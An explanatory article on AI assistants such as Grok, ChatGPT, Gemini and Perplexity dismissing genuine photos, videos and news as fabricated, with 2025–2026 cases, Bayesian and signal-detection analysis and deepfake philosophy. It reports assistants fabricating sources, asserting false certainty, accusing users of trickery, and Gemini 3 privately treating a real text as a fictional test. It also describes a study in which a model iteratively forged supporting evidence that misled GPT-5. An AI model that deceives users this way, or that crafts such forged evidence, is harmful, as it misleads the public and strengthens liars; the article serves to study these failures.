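# When AI assistants dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated

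## Two ways to be wrong about evidence

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok whether a photograph, recording, document or news report is real, and the assistants sometimes call genuine material fake. In June 2025 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the pictures the same day. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Grok placed the scene in Afghanistan during the American evacuation of 2021.

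Assistants also mistake fabricated evidence for genuine evidence. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same picture, while Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

*False dismissal* means treating genuine evidence as fabricated, or treating a real event as if it never happened. *False acceptance* means treating fabricated evidence as genuine.

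| | The assistant treats it as genuine | The assistant treats it as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence is genuine** | Correct acceptance | False dismissal |
| **The evidence is fabricated** | False acceptance | Correct dismissal |

A single event can lead to both errors. After a reported strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, Gemini and Grok attributed an authentic photograph of the victims' graves to a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that another picture of the burials, which people were sharing as real, was AI-generated. An assistant that gave the same answer for both pictures, whether "real" or "fake", would have been wrong about one of them.

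The table oversimplifies, because whether an edited picture counts as genuine depends on what someone offers it as evidence for. In December 2026, a photograph of the congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father was found to carry an AI watermark, though the scene was real. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explained that the watermark came from digital edits that hid parts of the picture to protect the family's privacy. The photograph is good evidence that the two men watched the game, but it doesn't reliably show what the blurred parts of the room looked like.

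### The forms of false dismissal

The simplest form of this error is calling a genuine image AI-generated. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a video of himself ordering coffee, amid rumours that he was dead. NDTV reported that Grok called the video a deepfake (a realistic digital forgery of a person) and said "nothing like this real event exists". The café had posted its own images of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves in the video to older pictures of the interior.

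An assistant that calls a picture "old footage from elsewhere" accepts that a camera took it but denies that it shows what the user thinks. When users asked Grok about a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza, Grok said it was taken on 10 August 2014 near Sinjar mountain in Iraq, according to DW, the German broadcaster. This kind of error is easy to mistake for good work because human fact-checkers do find that many viral pictures are old ones with new captions. The exact date and place also made Grok's answer look like the result of an archive search.

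An assistant can also deny that an event happened when no image is involved. On the morning in January 2026 when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT answered a question about it with "That didn't happen". It attributed the user's "confusion" to causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Marcus quotes the exchange in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Such a denial does more damage than a mistake about one photograph because it casts doubt on every true report of the event.

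Sometimes the assistant suspects the user of testing or tricking it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images, it dismissed them as fabricated and, in his words, "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a milder case. While editing the poster's newsletter on recent events in AI, Gemini 3 reasoned that it must treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". More evidence does not help against this kind of suspicion, because the assistant can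 treat each new article as part of the trick.

In the last form, the assistant says nothing false but hedges so heavily that it gives genuine evidence no weight. It says that it cannot verify the image, that images can be generated, and that the user should consult reliable sources. Often that is the right answer. Copilot's "insufficient evidence" about the state dinner was better than Grok's endorsement. Hedging becomes false dismissal when nothing the user could bring would change the answer. If the user adds the photographer's name, the original file and two newspapers' accounts of the scene, and the assistant repeats its first reply word for word, it has dismissed all of that material without calling it fake.

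### What an assistant has to go on

An assistant can examine the item itself (the pixels, sound or wording, and perhaps some metadata) and compare it with what it learned in training, which thins out or stops at a date known as the *training cutoff*. It can also look for more information if the company has connected a search tool and the model uses it.

Without search, the wording of a news report is weak evidence of whether it is genuine. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested this with news passages from 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They mixed one fabricated passage with every four genuine ones, showed each passage alone to four models and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages, but also 45.7% of the genuine ones. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model without search cannot check an event after its cutoff,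 so real and invented news look alike to it.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, the models identified it in 94% of sets. But they rarely raised doubts unprompted. When three of the same models made forecasts after reading five passages, including a fabricated article, 95% of their written explanations relied on the invented event and only about 6% questioned whether it was real. The same models would have wrongly dismissed a great deal of real evidence under one instruction and accepted a great deal of fabricated evidence under another.

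Training knowledge also has no sharp cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that locates cutoffs by asking models about dated events, put the cutoff of one of Google's Gemma 3 models in May 2024, although Google states August 2024. Past the cutoff, the larger Gemma 3 model declined to answer 46.1% of questions and the smaller one only 12.6%, so the smaller model may have made up answers more often. Declining is safer because a model usually has no information about an event after its cutoff, so denying that the event happened is a guess.

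Web search can help an assistant correct answers based on outdated training data. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) describes how Claude first answered that the capture had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. ChatGPT kept denying the capture. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concluded from the episode that these products can answer timely questions about the news, but their makers may not have optimised them for it.

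### The formulas

*Bayes' rule* determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. For example, a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an item is fabricated before anyone examines it. They depend on the *base rate*, the share of fabricated items among those an assistant is asked about. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the item is fabricated than if it is genuine. In Zhang and Stadie's test, one passage in five was fabricated, so the prior odds were 0.25. Models flagged 97.9% of fabricated passages and 45.7% of genuine ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.54, a probability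 of 35%, so roughly two in three flagged passages were genuine. If only one passage in a hundred had been fabricated, the same flag would have raised the probability of fabrication from 1% to about 2%.

An assistant that hedges heavily acts as if every likelihood ratio were 1, so it never updates its belief. An assistant can also start from the wrong prior. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports that a model labelled a genuine video of a construction accident fake on the grounds that the injury, an impalement on a steel bar, was "highly improbable". Such accidents are rare, and people film and post them for that reason. Since the model already had a video in front of it, the relevant prior was the share of such videos that are faked.

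A judge who says "fake" too often may be bad at telling fakes from genuine items, or may lean toward that answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It starts from the *hit rate*, the share of fabricated items that the judge calls fake, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of genuine items that the judge calls fake. The false-alarm rate is the rate of false dismissal, which *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) measures on real news articles and calls the false-positive rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

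d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

*Sensitivity*, d′, is 0 for a judge who cannot tell genuine items from fake ones, and it increases as the judge gets better at telling them apart. The *criterion*, c, is 0 for a judge who favors neither answer. When "fake" is the signal, a negative c means the judge is biased toward answering "fake".

For the four models together, z(0.979) is 2.03 and z(0.457) is −0.11, so d′ is about 2.14 and c is about −0.96. (The resemblance between this d′ and the likelihood ratio above is a coincidence.) The models therefore separated invented news from real news fairly well, but were strongly biased toward calling news fabricated. The standard model predicts that with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, they would have dismissed about 14% of the genuine passages instead of 46%, and missed about 14% of the fabricated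 ones instead of 2%. One of the four, GLM-5.3 Flash, was already closer to that criterion. It flagged 91.8% of fabricated passages and 19.9% of genuine ones, which gives a d′ of 2.24 and a c of −0.27.

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the counts. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this remedy when applying the formulas to faces, with "AI" as the signal.

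An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kim and colleagues asked 19 models to rate their confidence in each answer. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had an average confidence of 87.5% but was right 58.3% of the time, a gap of 29 points. In a starker case, NewsX reported that when a user asked Grok again about the café video, it replied that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake, a level of confidence at which a calibrated assistant is always right.

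Kim and colleagues also report the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.437, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always claiming 50% confidence.

Calibration alone is too weak a goal, though. If half of all items are fabricated, an assistant that gives every item a 50% chance of being fake is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which ones are fake. *Calibrated skepticism* also requires doubt to rise and fall with the evidence of fabrication, so that the stated probabilities match how often items are fake and differ between a forgery and a real photograph.

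### The liar's dividend

The phrase "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, an article by two American legal scholars, Chesney and Citron (2019). Most of the harms they list come from forgeries that people believe, but the liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gets from calling true evidence fake when people know that fakes exist. Chesney and Citron saw that successful public warnings increase this benefit, because false denials become more believable as people learn that video and audio can be forged. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, later found in survey experiments that such denials do win politicians support, mainly against written reports.

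In Chesney and Citron's account, the liar's dividend requires someone to lie, but an AI assistant can have the same effect without a liar. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in digital forensics, told Michigan Public (2025) that in the Newsom case, internet users began to wonder whether the picture of the sleeping troops was AI-generated, and some submitted it to ChatGPT, which told them it was fake. Newsom had posted the picture to criticise Trump's treatment of the troops. ChatGPT's answer weakened that criticism whether or not anyone in the administration disputed the photograph, and the users who asked may just have been curious.

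Dismissing genuine evidence can also harm the person telling the truth. Before the café video, social media users had claimed to see six fingers on Netanyahu's hand in earlier footage. Grok repeated the claim as its own finding after fact-checkers had already debunked it, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Netanyahu's team then released more footage to prove that he was alive, and Grok and the public declared each new video a deepfake.

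## Cases in which assistants called genuine evidence fake, 2025–2026

Most of the documented false dismissals come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to question Grok by tagging it under a post (Michigan Public, *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*, 2025). Its replies there are public, so fact-checkers can find its mistakes. ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity have made the same kinds of mistake, often in private conversations that became known only because someone published them.

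### The National Guard photographs (June 2025)

The San Francisco Chronicle published the photographs on 9 June 2025. It got them from an unnamed source and did not identify the building. One of the first people to reply to Newsom asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached an answer from ChatGPT. According to ChatGPT, the pictures came from a set titled "Afghanistan Evacuation" and showed troops resting at Kabul airport. It cited metadata dated 19 August 2021 and first publication three days later by DVIDS, the American military's picture service.

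Tuquero searched that publicly searchable archive for pictures of Kabul airport from those days and found no match. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) checked all 78 images that the archive had published on 22 August 2021 under the label ChatGPT gave, and found neither photograph. Reverse image searches, which look for copies of a picture online, found none from before 9 June 2025. These checks disproved the claim that the photographs showed Afghanistan but could not show where the troops were. Hany Farid told Michigan Public that his forensic team had separately authenticated the photograph Newsom shared.

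By then X users were accusing Newsom of blaming Trump for a scene from President Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan. The woman who had posted ChatGPT's answer found the Chronicle's article and wrote, "It is now clear that this was not in Afghanistan!" Grok repeated under several posts that the images came from Afghanistan, but it told at least one user that they were real and that the Chronicle had confirmed them, according to the Daily Dot.

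### Photographs of hunger in Gaza (August 2025)

Newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a begging girl in late July 2025. Grok said it was taken in Iraq and showed a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State, but the details changed between answers. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) quotes an answer that dated the picture to 10 August 2014. Dirga's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (2025) includes another that gave 11 August and credited the Reuters photographer Rodi Said. When a user asked whether the picture was from 2014, Grok cited "Reuters and multiple fact-checks".

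Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press took the photograph on 26 July 2025. It is one of 11 pictures from a community kitchen in the northern Gaza Strip, and another picture by Hana shows the same girl from a different angle. Dirga also looked through Said's photographs of Yazidi refugees from 2014. One shows a girl of similar age and features, but none is the picture from Gaza.

On 28 July, after other users objected, Grok wrote that it had checked the agency's archive and that the photograph was genuine. The next day it again told people that the girl was Yazidi. The correction had apparently not carried over between conversations.

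Grok made a similar mistake about pictures that Senator Bernie Sanders posted to rebut Netanyahu's statement that nobody was starving in Gaza. When a user asked only what year they were from, Grok answered that they showed malnourished children in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. According to the agency's records, they show Naima Abu Ful with her two-year-old son Yazan in Gaza's Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025. Users repeated Grok's answer under the senator's post, and DW found many people citing Grok's errors as evidence that the hunger was less severe than reported.

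### The video of Charlie Kirk's killing (September 2025)

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing activist and ally of President Trump, at Utah Valley University. Under posts containing an authentic video of the shooting, Grok called the clip a "meme edit" that used effects to make Kirk look shot, and added "he's fine and active as ever", according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes another reply, in which Grok dismissed the video as coming from "a sarcasm account".

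CBS News also found a dozen instances on the following day in which Grok said that Kirk was alive, and others in which it called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Perplexity's account on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about the death was fabricated.

Reports from the scene confirmed the shooting. Farid's company, GetReal Security, analysed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering. Farid had also seen AI-generated videos, so an assistant that treated every clip as genuine would have been wrong too.

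Grok was not cautious about naming a suspect. CBS News identified ten posts in which it named the wrong person. In one reply that NewsGuard recorded, Grok said the suspect was Michael Mallinson, a retired banker who was in Toronto at the time, and cited CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, none of which had reported this. Perplexity later removed its bot from X. Meanwhile, conspiracy theorists claimed that the real video was AI-generated and that the killing was staged.

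### Gemini 3 and the year 2025 (November 2025)

Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images, Wikipedia entries and Google image search results as evidence that the year was 2025. In his account, which *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes, the model accused him of using generative AI to defeat its challenges. It listed "dead giveaways" that the Wikipedia entries were generated and cited tiny details in the search thumbnails as signs of AI. All of the material was real, so the model was treating ordinary features as proof of forgery.

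Karpathy thought he had an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the date itself and, according to Digital Watch, apologised. It had rejected articles about 2025 from a user but accepted the same kind of material from its own search.

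Another user reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a code editor, and sometimes doubted even the results of web searches. An assistant can also disbelieve a text without saying so in its response. The newsletter writer whose text Gemini 3 treated as fiction received ordinary editing suggestions, with no sign that the model had taken GPT-5, an existing OpenAI model, to be fictional. She found out only by reading the summary of the model's reasoning.

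### The capture of Maduro (January 2026)

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Major news organisations had already reported the capture when an editor at Wired asked several chatbots about it that day. ChatGPT denied that it had happened, and Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Perplexity used information from late 2025, which has no bearing on an event in January 2026, to suggest that the user had been reading misinformation. Gemini and Claude reported the capture correctly.

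A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had therefore given it fewer computing resources. If so, the system checked the question less because it looked suspicious, although surprising questions about the news need more checking than most.

Marcus tried ChatGPT again a couple of hours later and found that it apparently no longer denied the capture. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. But in a test that Republic World (2026) published at about the same time, ChatGPT found news reports of the capture and treated them as speculation, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it.

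The error also spread to articles about Wired's test. msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) called the raid a "hypothetical, fabricated news event" and ChatGPT's denial "factually correct". The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* likewise said Wired had used "a fabricated scenario". Wired had tested whether chatbots knew about a real event, but both articles described the test as checking whether they could resist a false one. An assistant that found either article in a web search would have a source for the claim that the capture never happened.

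### The Glasgow fire (March 2026)

In March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. When a user asked Grok whether a photograph of the scene was real, Grok repeatedly insisted that it was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports no reason for this claim. Full Fact traced the scene to a street near the station and matched details in the photograph to other images and reports of the fire.

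While Israel was at war with Iran, someone posted a video of the same fire with a caption that falsely placed it in Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed that it showed a burning building there. Full Fact matched the footage to a clip from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. Grok later apologised and said it had misidentified the video.

### Netanyahu's café video (March 2026)

Rumours of Netanyahu's death had been spreading for days when he filmed himself ordering coffee. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026). Some of the supposed evidence was fabricated, including a video of a man resembling him on a heap of rubble, which had signs of AI generation.

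Assistants also had respectable reasons to start with more doubt than usual about a new video from Netanyahu's office. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, note that journalists had little or no access to his visits during the war and that his office distributed the videos. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) reports that its researchers had earlier caught an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

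The first video people doubted was of the Israeli prime minister's press conference on 12 March, which led to the claim that he had six fingers. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains that the extra finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger. On 13 March Grok told a user that the hand "clearly shows six fingers", which it called "a classic AI artifact". It also gave the opposite answer at least once. Oneindia reported that Grok attributed the oddities in the video to optical illusions and called the reports of his death misinformation.

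On 15 March, Netanyahu posted a video he had filmed at the Sataf, a café in the hills outside Jerusalem, in which he jokes about rumours of his death and holds up both hands to the camera. Grok replied the same day that it was "100% sure" the video was fake. According to NDTV, its reasons were that a prime minister would not chat about secret operations in a public café, that no outlet had reported such an event, and that "the original post even flags it as unreleased AI tech". Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip*, reports that other replies pointed to "static coffee levels" and "unnatural lip sync".

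These reasons were weak. A casual public appearance is unusual for a wartime leader, but Netanyahu had an obvious motive for one, since many people online were saying he was dead. A lack of news reports means little on the day a video comes out. Netanyahu's own caption was "They say I'm what? Watch", so the remark about unreleased AI technology presumably came from someone else who had shared the clip, and Grok treated that person's opinion as fact. Chowdhury attributes the visual oddities that users flagged with the coffee to heavy video compression.

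Reporters authenticated the video mainly by establishing where and when Netanyahu had filmed it. Reuters compared the interior with file images of the café, while PolitiFact used an older video of the interior that a design studio had posted in September 2025. To establish the date, Reuters relied on photos and videos the café had posted that Sunday.

Doubters replied that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024 and that the guards' face masks dated the footage to the pandemic. The date reads 2026 in sharper copies. Nilsson-Julien reports that guards from the unit that protects Israeli leaders have worn masks before to hide their identities.

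Detection software was less decisive. GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, computer scientists at Northwestern University, got mixed results, although their analysis also put the date on the terminal in 2026. Chowdhury's outlet, BOOM, sent the video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation specialising in video, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. They ran tools that look for swapped faces, mismatched lip movements, inconsistent pixels and unnatural motion. Some tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They attributed the smooth skin and blurred background to a phone's portrait mode. None of the teams found significant evidence of manipulation, and the verdict was that the video was very likely authentic.

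Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a screenshot in which an AI detector labelled the video as digitally created. Tal Hagin, a verification expert, told Nilsson-Julien that many detectors look for statistical abnormalities, so they may flag a real person holding a hand in an odd position.

The mixed detector results could therefore be used to argue either way. Their likelihood ratio was near 1, because real phone videos compressed by X can produce mixed results as easily as forgeries can. The café's own pictures were stronger evidence that Netanyahu had been there, since a forger would have needed the café's help or a second set of forgeries on its account.

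On 16 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors, but the doubts continued. Users noticed that his ring vanished in some frames, and a Community Note (a correction that X users write and rate) called the footage fake. Chowdhury thinks a dropped frame or compression almost certainly made the ring vanish.

The next day Netanyahu appeared in a video with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said Trump had sent him to check that Netanyahu was all right. According to NDTV, Grok told one user that this was "satirical AI-generated content, not a real meeting clip". It told another, just as confidently, that the video was "authentic real-world footage", and listed natural walking, consistent shadows and speech that matched the lips. Huckabee replied to the first answer, "I was there. No AI on this at all!" The Tribune's *Israel tries and fails to put Netanyahu death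 rumours to rest* reports that some users found fault with the lighting and reflections in another video, on 18 March, which showed Netanyahu with defence officials at a command centre in Tel Aviv.

AI Incident Database's *Grok Reportedly Misclassified Netanyahu Proof-of-Life Video as AI-Generated Deepfake* records the case as an error by Grok. But *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, lists the genuine café video as a suspected deepfake and classes it as a hazard. The OECD entry's text is labelled "AI generated".

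### The second half of 2026

In a case from October 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's AI detector, a specialised tool rather than a chatbot, described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The politicians who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The evidence that these images are genuine is weaker than in the other cases, because it rests partly on the politicians' word, and Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real".

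The label "made or edited" is also ambiguous, since it would fit both an invented scene and a real one with blurred parts, like the Khanna photograph.

### The cases by form of dismissal

| Form of dismissal | Cases | What refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a real image generated, edited or staged | Kirk video; Glasgow photograph; Netanyahu's press conference, café and Huckabee videos | Other pictures of the scene, a matched location, witnesses, forensic analysis |
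| Placing a real image in another country and year | National Guard photographs; Gaza photographs | Picture agency records, a search of the archive that the assistant cited |
| Denying the event | Kirk's death (Grok, Perplexity); Maduro's capture (ChatGPT, Perplexity) | News reports already online |
| Accusing the user of trickery | Karpathy and Gemini 3 | The model's own web search |
| Hedging about a confirmed event | Kirk's death (Grok called the reports "conflicting"); Maduro's capture (ChatGPT in Republic World's test) | News reports already online |

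Kirk's death appears in three rows because Grok gave different users different answers. It did the same with fabricated material. In June 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tabulated more than 300 of Grok's replies about one AI-generated video of a bombed airport. Michigan Public reports that the verdict sometimes changed from one minute to the next. A screenshot of one false dismissal therefore doesn't show what the assistant told other users.

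These cases show that assistants from several companies have dismissed genuine evidence, but not how often this happens. Fact-checkers write about an assistant's mistakes far more than about its correct answers, and Grok's mistakes are the easiest to find. The same laboratory analysed more than 100,000 posts in which users asked Grok about the war between Israel and Iran during the war's first three days. A dozen wrong replies could be nearly all the errors among that many answers, or only the few that somebody noticed. Estimating the rate requires testing assistants on claims whose truth is already known, as Full Fact did in 2026 with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

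## The case for doubting evidence until it is authenticated

An assistant could avoid most false acceptances by treating every photograph, recording and document as unproven until someone has authenticated it. If a user uploaded a video of a minister taking a bribe, the assistant would reply that the video proves little so far, however realistic it looks. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video and audio partly because faking them used to take a lot of time and money, whereas anyone can make up a spoken statement. When fakes take little time or money to make, viewers lose that reason to trust any recording, including a genuine one.

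### How fakes weaken genuine recordings

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, developed this argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He compares videos to the colouring of coral snakes. A predator can infer from the bright bands that a snake is venomous, as long as few harmless snakes have them. Where harmless king snakes with the same bands are common, the bands are a less reliable sign of danger, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, notes that the effect depends on the observer, since a snake expert can still tell the species apart. How much fakes reduce what an assistant can learn from real images therefore depends partly on how well it can spot generated ones.

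Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain how Fallis measures the information in a recording. He divides one probability by another:

P(recording | the event happened) ÷ P(recording | the event did not happen)

This is a likelihood ratio about the event and not about the item.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a politician took a bribe, before anyone sees a video. If the politician took it, there is a 10% chance that a genuine video comes out. There is also some chance that an enemy circulates a convincing fake, whether or not the bribe happened. The evidence weakens as that chance rises:

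| Chance that someone circulates a convincing fake | Likelihood ratio of a video | Probability of the bribe, given a video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 | 84% |
| 1% | 10.9 | 36% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 5.5% |

The video makes the bribe very likely if fakes are rare, but barely changes the probability if they are common. Atencia-Linares and Artiga give a simpler example, in which the probability that a video of a politician's crime is true falls from 0.9 to 0.5 once deepfakes exist. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so if the prior odds are unchanged, the likelihood ratio is a ninth of what it was.

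In this example, the ratio falls toward 1 but never below it. If the chance of a fake is 10%, a video of the bribe is almost certainly forged, because genuine videos of bribes are rare. Yet the bribe is still slightly more likely than it was before the video appeared. Fallis's argument therefore does not support an assistant that concludes an event did not happen because the video of it is probably fake.

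*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) argues that even rare fakes can undermine some of the knowledge people get from videos. Some philosophers think that a person knows something only if the belief is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. On this view, if a viewer could easily have come across one sophisticated deepfake, beliefs from genuine videos are unsafe and so don't count as knowledge, even if the vast majority of them are true. This matters much less for an assistant that states probabilities, because one fake among thousands of genuine videos barely changes the likelihood ratio.

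### Recordings as a check on testimony

The philosopher Regina Rini is more concerned with how recordings affect what people say. Her example in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) is the assassination of President Kennedy. Speed, emotion, distance and memory made it hard to tell which witnesses to trust about the shots. The Zapruder film, a bystander's home movie, gave investigators an independent check on all the witnesses' accounts.

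Rini thinks recordings matter even more for what she calls passive regulation. People who describe a public event know that a recording of it may turn up, so they have a reason to be honest and careful even if nobody was filming. She argues that our reasonable trust in testimony depends to a surprising extent on this possibility.

A recording can play this role only if it doesn't rest on somebody's word. Habgood-Coote (2023) disagrees with Rini but summarises her reasoning in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*. On Rini's view, a video used to let viewers see an event for themselves. If it might be a deepfake, they have to trust whoever made it, and the video becomes something like another piece of testimony.

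Rini's argument is a good reason for assistants to authenticate recordings, but not to disbelieve them by default. Liars can support their lies with forged recordings if assistants vouch for the forgeries. But dismissing genuine recordings also helps liars, because they no longer have to fear being exposed by one, and this increases the liar's dividend.

### Forging evidence for an assistant

Assistants also give forgers a new target. A forger who deceives an assistant, rather than a single viewer, may reach everyone who asks it about the same event. Those users get the false claim from a product with no apparent stake in it. Zhang and Stadie's forecasting test showed that one invented article among five can easily steer a model's reasoning.

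In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the forger revises the evidence. They took 200 genuine news articles in each of eight subjects and had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, write three false claims about each article, 4,800 in total. The claims were easy, moderately hard or hard to recognise as false. A hard claim stays close to the article but distorts or omits something that changes its conclusion.

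GPT-4.1 then wrote the supporting evidence in three roles. As planner, it wrote three social media comments implying that the claim was true. As reviewer, it assessed whether each comment looked authentic, and as refiner, it rewrote the comment to address the criticism. It repeated the review and rewriting for five rounds.

One false claim was that a solar eclipse could disrupt mobile phones across Latin America for hours. The planner's comment only expressed surprise that eclipses could affect phones. After the reviewer flagged the missing source, the refiner credited the warning to experts on "a major Latin American television network". The reviewer then flagged that the network and experts were unnamed. By the third round, the evidence cited Televisión Nacional de Chile's interviews with local astronomers, and the reviewer found that it appeared authentic. Across the set, the share of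 items that mentioned one of five well-known news organisations, such as the BBC or Reuters, rose from under 1% to 28%.

Wan and colleagues asked several models how strongly they believed each claim, on a scale from 1 to 5. Since all the claims were false, they counted any score of 3 or below as correct. GPT-5 did as follows on the hard claims:

| Evidence shown with the claim | GPT-5's accuracy |
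|---|---|
| None | 95.3% |
| The planner's first comments | 99.0% |
| After one round of revision | 38.8% |
| After three rounds | 25.6% |
| After five rounds | 24.6% |

The crude comments made GPT-5 slightly more suspicious, but after one round of revision they convinced it of most of the claims. The model that wrote the forgeries was weaker than GPT-5. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen-turbo, did worse with step-by-step reasoning. After three rounds, its accuracy was 55% with reasoning off and 29% with it on. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the material they are given is coherent than to whether it agrees with their existing knowledge.

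False beliefs also affected the models' advice. Wan and colleagues took 800 claims on which the fabricated evidence had misled GPT-5 and asked it related everyday questions. The evidence changed 29% of its recommendations, often from cautious advice to something potentially harmful.

The test was harsh in some ways. The prompt asked for a judgement "based on the provided evidence" and supplied no opposing evidence. Wan and colleagues also asked human experts in misinformation to rate a sample of the evidence without using search engines, and the experts rated 89.5% of it as at least moderately credible. GPT-5's accuracy fell less on false claims from collections of real-world misinformation, from 96% to 54% after five rounds.

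A more serious problem is that the test contained no true claims, so a model that disbelieved everything would have scored 100%. In signal detection terms, Wan and colleagues measured a hit rate (how often a model rejected false claims) without a false-alarm rate (how often it rejected true ones). A better score could mean that a model was better at telling true claims from false ones (a higher d′) or just that it was more inclined to disbelieve claims.

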